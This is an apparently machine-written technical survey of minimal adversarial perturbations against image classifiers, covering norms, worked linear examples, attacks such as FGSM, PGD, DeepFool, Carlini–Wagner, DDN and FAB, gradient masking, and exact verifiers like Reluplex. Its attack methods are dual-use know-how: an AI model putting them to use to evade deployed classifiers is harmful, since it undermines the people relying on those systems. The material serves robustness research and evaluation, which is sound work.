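# Minimal adversarial perturbations of single images, and why they do not certify a whole network

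## What a minimal perturbation measures

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 or "whale". A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to one image that makes the classifier return a different label. For neural networks with ordinary training, this change is usually tiny and often too small for a person to see. Since 2013, researchers have worked on finding and measuring these changes, and on proving that no change below a certain size will alter an image's label.

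Three public image collections recur in this work. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The discovery

Concern that someone might alter an input to evade a learned classifier began in computer security, particularly in spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces it to work by Dalvi and colleagues that predates 2014, the commonly assumed starting date. That early work mostly dealt with simple classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a method for attacking any classifier with a smooth enough score. They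 computed the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, and used it to change the image step by step in the direction that lowered the score.

For their demonstration, they trained a linear classifier on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s. They then altered a 3, capping the total change at 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible across its 784 pixels. The classifier labelled the altered image as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled one. The practical target was malware in PDF files, where adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file almost always got it past a linear detector.

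In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They looked for the closest image that would receive a chosen wrong label, and found a very close one for every image they tried. They suggested that such images sit in small pockets that random sampling around the original rarely hits. An altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training images.

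### From pixels to a distance

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each number to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), as is usual. A greyscale MNIST digit has 784 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072. Here x denotes the list and d its length. The classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the label is the class with the highest score.

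Suppose class i wins. The margin is the gap between its score and the next highest:

margin(x) = fᵢ(x) − max fⱼ(x), over all classes j other than i.

Two classes tie for first place at inputs where the margin is zero. These inputs form the decision boundary, and an image must cross it if gradual changes alter its label.

A perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one for each entry of x. Its size depends on the norm, that is, on the rule for boiling the list down to a single number. Four are in common use:

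- l0 counts the entries that change at all (for colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels).
- l1 adds up the sizes of the changes.
- l2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- l-infinity is the largest single change.

For the list (3, 4), the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms are 2, 7, 5 and 4. None of them matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in all four norms and still be invisible to a viewer.

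With a norm in hand, the robustness radius has an exact definition, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write as an optimisation problem:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ such that fⱼ(x + δ) ≥ fᵢ(x + δ) for some class j other than i, with every entry of x + δ still between 0 and 1.

The δ that achieves the minimum is the minimal perturbation. It moves the image onto the decision boundary, where the top classes tie, and any further step across it changes the label. The radius is the distance from the image to this boundary.

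An attack is a search for such a δ. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, as in the formula. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as 7 for this 3, so the smallest targeted change is never smaller than the smallest untargeted one. For a given perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the classifier is locally robust at x if every allowed input within ε of x gets the same label as x. This holds for any ε below r(x).

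The formula compares the network's labels for the original and altered images, without using the correct label of either. If the network labels a photograph of a cat as "dog", the radius at that photograph is the distance to the nearest image that the network labels as something else. If the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label for a 3 is large enough to turn the image into a 7, it is still minimal, but the result is not an adversarial example because the correct label has changed too. An adversarial example must keep its original correct label, which somebody has to check by looking at the image or enforce by keeping the perturbation small.

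### The linear case, worked through

For a linear classifier the radius comes out of a short calculation, and most of the intuition in the subject comes from it. Take two classes and a single score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a list of weights, w·x means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and the sign of f decides the label. Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2), and ignore the limit on pixel values for the moment. The score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12.

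Adding δ to x changes the score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −12. How small can δ be? Hölder's inequality gives the answer: w·δ can never exceed, in size, the product of ‖δ‖ in the chosen norm and ‖w‖ in what mathematicians call the dual norm. The dual of l2 is l2 itself, while l1 and l-infinity are each other's duals. Hence

r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, with ‖w‖ in the dual norm,

and some δ always achieves it. The three norms of w are already on the table, 7, 5 and 4.

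In l2 the radius is 12/5 = 2.4. The minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and projects the point onto it at (1.56, 0.08). *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds its attack on this projection. In l-infinity the radius is 12/7, about 1.71, and both entries decrease by that amount, because changing the second entry as much as the first does not increase the norm. In l1 the radius is 12/4 = 3, and the minimal perturbation puts the whole change on the entry with the largest weight, moving the point to (3, −1). The l0 measure has no dual and needs separate treatment. Without a limit on pixel values, changing one entry is always enough here.

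The score alone does not determine the distance to the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 120, but it also raises the norm of w tenfold, so the boundary does not move and the radius is still 2.4. An input with a high score can be very close to the boundary if the weights are large.

With more than two classes, each other class j has its own boundary with the predicted class i, and the difference fᵢ − fⱼ is again linear, with weights wᵢ − wⱼ. The distance to each boundary is the score difference divided by the norm of the weight difference, and the radius is the smallest of these distances. The nearest boundary need not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, if a class scores 2 points below the predicted class and the weight difference has norm 1, its boundary is 2 units away, while a class that scores 3 points below with a weight difference of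 norm 6 has a boundary half a unit away.

### Why many pixels make small changes enough

For an MNIST-sized input with 784 weights, each of size 1, and a score of 10, the l1 norm of the weights is 784, so the l-infinity radius is 10/784, or about 0.013. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, that is a shift of just over three levels per pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if n weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε·m·n. The effect of a fixed change per pixel therefore grows with the number of pixels.

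Other norms give different radii for the same classifier and image. The l2 radius is 10/28, about 0.36, and the l1 radius is 10. In l0, at least ten pixels must change, since each pixel can move by at most 1. Radii in different norms cannot be meaningfully compared without such a conversion.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less than an adversarial perturbation does. If each of the 784 pixels is shifted up or down by 0.013 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.36 instead of the 10 needed to change the classification. The noise must be about 28 (√784) times larger to typically move the score that far. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove that this factor of roughly √d holds for linear classifiers with typical weights, and extend the result to classifiers whose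 boundary is nearly flat close to the image. Their experiments on deep networks agreed with the prediction. A network can therefore pass every random-noise test it is given and still have a very small radius.

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured the worst case on a real linear model, a classifier that told MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

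Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, and pixel values are limited, so a pixel already at 0 cannot go lower. Because of this limit, the true radius can be larger than the simple formula gives, but never smaller.

Much of the linear case carries over to ReLU networks, the standard subject of exact analysis. Each unit outputs either zero or its input, and as long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function. The input space therefore splits into a huge number of regions, each with its own linear function. Croce and colleagues compare the distance from x to the edge of its region with the distance from x to the decision boundary as the region's linear function would place it. If the boundary is closer, the linear formula gives the exact radius, but if the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on the radius. In networks with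 ordinary training, the regions are small, so this bound is too small to be of much use.

### Bounds from above and from below

Outside such lucky cases nobody can write the radius down, and researchers close in on it from two sides.

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. If an attack finds a label-changing perturbation of size 3, the radius is at most 3. Different attacks return different distances for the same image (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*), so it is sensible to run several and keep the smallest distance.

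A certificate gives a lower bound: a guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label. In the two-entry example, suppose an analyst does not know the weights but does know that the score can never change by more than 6 per unit of l2 distance. (The smallest number for which such a statement is true is the Lipschitz constant of the score; here it is 5.) A score of 12 then cannot reach zero within a distance of 2, so 2 is a certificate. Suppose also that an attacker tries changing only the second entry, and succeeds at a distance of 3. Between them they know that

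2 ≤ r(x) ≤ 3,

and the true value is 2.4. Better attacks lower the right-hand number and better proofs raise the left-hand one. When the two meet, the radius is known exactly.

A failed attack gives no bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that would succeed. In PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other classifiers because their scores were nearly flat over large areas. The search had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it evaded the same networks far more often.

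*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A certificate around a misclassified image guarantees that the network makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood.

The most common way to enlarge the radius is adversarial training, which means attacking the network while it learns and training it on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on MNIST, with a fast one-step attack, and the error rate on that attack's images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

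choose the network's parameters to minimise the average, over images, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

The loss is a number that is high when the network does badly on the right label. Adversarial training uses an attack to estimate the largest loss a perturbation can cause, then uses ordinary training to minimise it. The best networks tested kept an accuracy of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tried. But an attack may miss the worst perturbation, in which case training minimises an underestimate of the largest loss. Adversarial training can therefore produce a robust network but, as Brau and colleagues observe, it doesn't guarantee robustness, which has to be shown by other means.

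### One image, images like these, every input

People ask "is this classifier robust?" and mean at least three different things by it.

The size of the minimal perturbation measures how robust the network is at a single image. Lower and upper bounds on that size give an approximate measure. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, call this a local property because it concerns a specific input.

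Someone asking whether a classifier is robust may mean on the kind of images it will be used on. Answering that requires a probability distribution over images. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and still labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead divide the l2 radius at each image by the image's l2 length and average the results. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, their attack gave an estimate of 0.0019, so a change of about a fifth of one percent of the image's length was enough on average to change the label. Both measures are estimated from a finite sample of images, and an average does not show whether some images have a radius close to zero.

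Or they may be asking whether the network is robust at every input in some stated domain, rather than with high probability. This is domain-wide robustness, which papers usually call global robustness. One bad input disproves it, however many good ones have been found. For the linear classifier, it is easy to go from one image to the whole domain, because the same w and b give the radius at every input. A ReLU network has, in effect, a different w and b in every region, and the radius at one image depends only on the regions between that image and its nearest decision boundary.

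## Attacks: searching for the smallest change to one image

Most attacks need white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's weights. The attacker can then run a forward pass to get the class scores and a backward pass to get the gradient. Researchers measure how much computation an attack takes by counting these passes or timing it.

### Why the search is hard

For a linear classifier, the boundary with each other class is flat, and a formula gives the nearest point on it. A network's boundary bends, which makes the minimisation non-convex. In a convex problem, the straight line between any two allowed solutions contains only allowed solutions, and the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the best solution. Here the allowed solutions are the images with a changed label. Two such images can lie on opposite sides of x, and the line between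 them then passes through x, whose label is unchanged. A downhill search can therefore stop at a local minimum, a boundary point that is closer to x than the boundary points near it, even though another part of the boundary is closer.

In a ReLU network, the problem splits into convex problems, one for each combination of linear region and wrong label, but a large network has far too many regions to go through. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe the problem as NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They add that no attack is best everywhere, since the result depends on the network, the images and the time available.

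### A penalty in place of a condition

Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l and asked for the smallest l2 change r such that the network labels x + r as l. This condition is either true or false, so it has no slope for a search to follow. They replaced it with a loss that falls as the network's probability for l rises:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

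The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the change small relative to making it succeed. For each trial value of c, the attack runs box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and here keeps every pixel in range. A line search over c then looks for the smallest perturbation that still produces the label l. This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

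"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported the root-mean-square change per pixel. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers, an average change of 0.058, or an l2 length of about 1.6, was enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about 17 times larger made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the right label. For AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065. Classifiers that required larger changes were not always better. In linear classifiers, a heavy penalty on the weights raised the average change from 0.062 to 0.14 but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

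The search was slow. On a 2015 laptop, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed more than four seconds for one MNIST digit and more than 50 seconds for one image on their larger CIFAR-10 network.

### One gradient, one step

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a single gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)),

where J is the loss for the correct label. Every pixel moves by ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this is exactly the worst-case change described earlier. With ε = 0.25, a ten-class linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered MNIST test digits. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional network mislabelled 87% of altered CIFAR-10 images.

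This method tests whether one step of size ε changes the label, but does not try to reduce ε. A researcher can repeat it with many values of ε and keep the smallest one that works, but the direction always comes from the slope at x, and a long step leaves the area where that slope applies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets a few images kept their labels however large ε became. When Carlini and Wagner searched for an ε that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label, the method succeeded on 42% of MNIST digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs.

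Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead of one. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. PGD is much stronger than the one-step method and became the standard attack for adversarial training, but each run still tests only one budget.

### Stepping to the nearest linear boundary

DeepFool does look for a short distance. It treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats. If i is the original label and xₜ the current point, one iteration computes for every other class j

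gapⱼ = fᵢ(xₜ) − fⱼ(xₜ) and wⱼ = ∇fⱼ(xₜ) − ∇fᵢ(xₜ),

picks the class with the smallest gapⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖, and moves to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (gapⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖²) · wⱼ.

DeepFool repeats these steps until the label changes. The steps tend to land on the decision boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

An example with a two-entry input shows how DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point. Let the score be f(u, v) = uv − 1, with its sign as the label, so that the boundary is the curve uv = 1. Start at (3, 1), where the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 3). The first step is −(2/10)·(1, 3), which leads to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 0.12. The second step leads to (2.794, 0.358), almost on the boundary and 0.674 from the start. The nearest boundary point to the start is (2.923, 0.342), at a distance of 0.662. DeepFool missed it because the second step moved toward the boundary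 point nearest to (2.8, 0.4) rather than the one nearest to (3, 1). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method is greedy and does not always find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool typically needed fewer than three iterations. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the perturbation's l2 norm averaged 0.20 times the image's with DeepFool, 0.25 times with L-BFGS and 1.0 times with the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, L-BFGS more than four seconds and the fast gradient sign method 20 milliseconds.

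They also showed how a poor attack can mislead. They gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on fast-gradient images and measured its robustness as training went on, using both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The benefit of the training looked larger with the fast gradient sign method, which also missed the loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first round.

### A better penalty

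Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty idea and tested each part of it. For a target label t, their l2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g = max(largest fⱼ over j other than t − fₜ, 0).

The penalty g is the amount by which the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class, and it is zero once the target class's score is at least that high.

The two-class linear example from earlier, with a score of 12 and a weight vector of length 5, shows what c does. Moving a distance s straight towards the boundary adds s² to the total and leaves a penalty of c·(12 − 5s). The total is smallest at s = 2.5c as long as this is short of the boundary. With c = 0.5 the search stops at 1.25 and the label stays the same. From c = 0.96 upwards it stops exactly at the boundary, at the true distance of 2.4. In a network, a large c can also be a problem, because the first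 steps lower the penalty as fast as possible without regard to distance, and the search ends at a boundary point further away than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. They therefore ran a binary search of 20 rounds for the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round. In 70% of cases, the c chosen this way gave a distance within 5% of that for the best c.

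Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly used, and the best found adversarial examples about a third as far from the original image. Cross-entropy depends on probabilities, and a confident network's probabilities barely change when the image changes slightly. Its average gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image, so a penalty weight c large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

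The l2 attack keeps each altered pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. It runs the search from several random points near the image to lower the risk of a bad local minimum. The l0 attack repeats the l2 search, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the search fails. The l-infinity attack penalises only the changes above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

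The attacks succeeded on every image. For the easiest wrong label, the average l2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel could produce any chosen label. The l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

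### Doing without the penalty

Most of that cost comes from the search over c. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, so no single value suits them all. Their attack, DDN, has no penalty. It keeps the direction of the perturbation and its length as two separate quantities and repeats four operations:

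1. Compute the gradient of the loss, scale it to a fixed length, and add it to the direction.
2. If the current image has a changed label, cut the length by 5%; if not, raise it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the new length.
4. Clip every pixel to the allowed range.

Once the search reaches the decision boundary, successes and failures alternate. Cutting the perturbation's length by 5% and then raising it by 5% multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the perturbation keeps shrinking slowly while its direction improves.

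Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 images from each collection and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives the average l2 distance over successful attacks, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.396 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| DeepFool | 1.969 (98) | 0.180 (25) | 0.380 (41) |
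| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

The ImageNet run took over 35 hours with the Carlini–Wagner attack and under ten minutes with 100 steps of DDN. DeepFool's MNIST figure makes it look better than it was, because it succeeded on only 75% of the digits. Its CIFAR-10 figure of 0.18 is far below the 0.85 that Carlini and Wagner measured for DeepFool on a network of the same design. A gap that wide suggests implementation and settings can matter as much as the method, and a comparison run by an attack's inventors deserves some caution.

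The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, works in all four norms. According to Scionis and colleagues, FMN stores the smallest successful perturbation so far, shrinks the allowed radius towards the size of that perturbation after a success, and increases the radius after a failure.

Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, fixes DeepFool's weakness. At each step it computes the same linear boundary as DeepFool, but projects both the current point and the original image onto it and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. In the two-entry example, projecting the original point (3, 1) onto the second linear boundary gives (2.906, 0.342), which is across the true boundary and 0.665 from the original. DeepFool's result is 0.674 away, and the smallest possible distance is 0.662. FAB gives the original image's projection a small weight, at most 10% in the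 MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, because the linear approximation is reliable only near the current point. Each time FAB finds an adversarial image, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

Croce and Hein attacked six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. In l2, the average robust accuracy was 56% under DeepFool, 45% under both Carlini–Wagner and PGD, and 36% under FAB. In l-infinity, PGD was nearly as strong as FAB, and on a subset of ImageNet it was slightly stronger in both norms. However, PGD had to run again for every budget, while a single run of FAB gives a distance for each image and so covers every budget.

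### Using the labels alone

Some systems return only a label, without scores or gradients. The boundary attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) works on such systems. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, usually far from x. It then repeatedly proposes a move that combines a small random step along the boundary with a small step towards x, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. When hardly any step towards x succeeds, the attack has reached a local minimum.

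*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports that this trial and error can take hundreds of thousands of updates to produce a good result, and that the distances are comparable to those of DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Because the boundary attack uses no gradients, it also works against defences whose only effect is to make gradients useless.

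### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Nobody knows the true minimum distance for large networks, so researchers have to compare attacks with each other. The AttackBench framework gives every attack the same number of passes through the network and records the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. It scores each attack by how close its robustness curve comes to the curve drawn from these smallest distances.

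Suppose the network labels three images correctly, and the smallest known distances for them are 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, which is 1 below the largest. Now suppose an attack finds distances of 1, 2.5 and 4. The score caps each distance at the largest of the smallest known distances, so the 4 counts as 3. The attack's average is then 2.17, which is 0.83 below 3, and its score is 0.83 divided by 1, or 0.83. A perfect score of 1 means that no attack in the pool did better on any image, but all of them may still have missed a smaller perturbation.

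Scionis and colleagues used this score in 2026 to choose combinations of attacks for 30 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Their procedure repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack most improved the combined result per pass, up to 4,000 passes per image. In l0, it gave 3,200 passes to σ-zero, an attack designed for that norm. In l-infinity, it gave 800 to FMN. In l2, it gave none to DDN or FMN. ALMA and PDGD, two newer attacks that bring back the penalty but adjust its weight during the run, together received 2,400, and a version of PGD that adapts its own budget received the remaining 1,600. Because the procedure selects attacks by how much they add to the others, this result does not mean that DDN is weak on its own.

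Rony and colleagues' 2018 results already showed why it helps to combine attacks. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, they measured average l2 distances of 4.96 with DeepFool, 2.08 with Carlini–Wagner and 1.84 with DDN. Keeping the smallest of the three distances for each image lowered the average to 1.69. Anyone who had used DeepFool alone would have thought the network about three times as robust as the combined result showed.

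### How an attack misses a perturbation that exists

Even on ordinary networks, the search often simply fails to find a perturbation that exists. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran ℓ1 attacks with an extra limit on how far any single entry could change. The extra limit only removes candidate perturbations, so a perfect search could never succeed more often with it. But on one ImageNet network, the success rate of an adaptive form of PGD rose from 63.5% to 67.25% when no entry could change by more than 4 of 255 levels. The search without this limit had missed a valid perturbation for at least 3.75% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such results to the limited computation available to the search.

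Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step size often cycles between the same few points at the edge of the budget. Each step depends only on the current point, so once the search returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same loop forever. They stop the run when this happens, which saves up to 96% of the computation without changing the result. A loop proves only that this run will fail, and a different starting point or step size may still find a label-changing perturbation within the budget.

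Gradient masking is a more systematic failure, in which the gradients near the image are zero, random or misleading even though the boundary is close. A well-studied case is defensive distillation, a defence from 2015 that trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division after training. Training makes the scores about 100 times larger to offset the division. Once the division is removed, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them off, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero. The defence appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

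Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the scores instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on every image even after distillation. Distillation had raised the average l2 distance to the easiest wrong label from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the scores by 100 again made the old L-BFGS attack work. The fast gradient sign method still failed after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

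The scale of the scores distorted a later evaluation in the same way. Croce and Hein attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network within an l-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced robust accuracy only to 90.2%. When they divided the network's scores by a million, which does not change its labels or decision boundaries, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% and needed no adjustment, because it uses the ratio of a score gap to the gap's gradient, and rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor.

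Other defences masked gradients by design. Some put a step without a usable gradient in front of the network, for example by converting each pixel's brightness into a string of zeros and ones. Others switched off units at random, so the gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke defences of both kinds in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. According to Rony and colleagues, the attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the step that lacks a usable gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They also report that adversarial training in the form given by Mądry and colleagues was the only defence in those experiments that withstood the attacks.

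Even the best current pools of attacks have this limitation. Scionis and colleagues include only gradient-based attacks and warn that their results are unreliable for defences that mask gradients.

### What a found distance proves

If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size d, the robustness radius is at most d, and one forward pass on the altered image can confirm this. The check should use the image as a file would store it, with every pixel rounded to one of 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner found perturbations so small that rounding sometimes undid them, and they had to adjust individual pixels afterwards.

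The gap between d and the true radius r is harder to establish. Dividing d by a certified lower bound on r gives the largest factor by which d can exceed r. In the earlier linear example, the bounds are 2 and 3, so the factor is 1.5. For a deep network, a lower bound based on the Lipschitz constant is usually so small that the factor is too large to be useful.

If an image is close to the boundary and the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, a search that moves in a straight line at an angle θ to the shortest route reaches the boundary after a distance of about r/cos θ, where r is the shortest distance. An error of 10 degrees in direction adds only 1.5% to the distance, and an error of 45 degrees adds 41%. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) develops error bounds for estimated l2 distances.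 Its estimates come close to the true distance for images near the boundary. For images further away, the boundary can bend closer to the image in a direction that the search never tried. On small networks, exact solvers can directly measure the gap between the distance a search finds and the true minimum.

A failed attack alone proves nothing about the radius, because the search may have missed an adversarial example by stopping in a local minimum, running in a loop or following a useless gradient. Using more attacks, starting points and steps makes a failure stronger evidence of robustness, but it doesn't establish a lower bound. Successful attacks also can't establish which of two images or networks has the larger radius. If an attack finds a distance of 2 for one network and 3 for another, the second network's true radius may still be 1.

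## Exact computation: proving that a perturbation is the smallest

Given a ReLU network, an image x and a budget ε, a complete verifier returns either an input within ε of x that the network labels differently or a proof that no such input exists. A failed attack does not provide such a proof. Repeating the query with different budgets brackets the robustness radius to any desired precision, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

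### From a network to a list of cases

The query becomes a list of constraints. For an l-infinity budget, each pixel must stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. Each unit's input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, which gives a linear equation. One more constraint requires another class to score at least as high as the original class. Any solution describes a perturbation that reaches or crosses the decision boundary. If there is no solution, the network is locally robust at x.

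The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network. Each ReLU is either on (its input is at least 0) or off (its input is at most 0). If the state of every ReLU is fixed, a standard linear-programming solver can solve the problem quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

A network with two inputs, u and v, shows how a verifier avoids going through them all. Let its two units and its score be

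p = max(0, u − v), q = max(0, v − u), f = 0.5 − p − q,

with the sign of f as the label. At x = (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.5. With ε = 0.2, both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so u − v lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and each unit outputs at most 0.4. Carrying ranges forward like this is called interval arithmetic. It shows that the score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is not enough for a proof. The bound is too low because it lets both units reach 0.4 at once, although one is always off when the other is on.

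Splitting on the first unit removes the problem. If the unit is on, q = 0, and if it is off, p = 0. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases, so neither contains a label change and the radius is more than 0.2. With ε = 0.3, the first case contains the point (0.8, 0.2), where the score is −0.1, and the verifier returns that point as a counterexample.

Some units, called stable units, need no split. A third unit computing max(0, u + v) would be on throughout the smaller box, where u + v is at least 0.6, so the verifier could treat it as linear. A smaller budget makes more units stable, so the difficulty of a query depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network.

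### Reluplex: splitting only when necessary

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reached 300 units by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts from trial values, some of which are out of range. It then corrects one out-of-range value at a time, adjusting others so that the equations still hold.

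Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows them to be inconsistent. For example, a unit might temporarily have an input of −1 and an output of 3. The algorithm corrects these pairs one at a time, just as it corrects out-of-range values. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when these corrections don't resolve the inconsistency, and many units never need a split.

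Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks have five inputs, such as the speed and course of a nearby aircraft, and return advice on whether to turn. For certain inputs, Reluplex proved that small perturbations do not change the advice.

### Units as on/off variables

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, passed the case-splitting to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative lower bound L and a positive upper bound U. Its output y equals max(0, z) exactly when some a, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

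y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. With a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The solver can then minimise the l1, l2 or l-infinity distance directly, or check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance.

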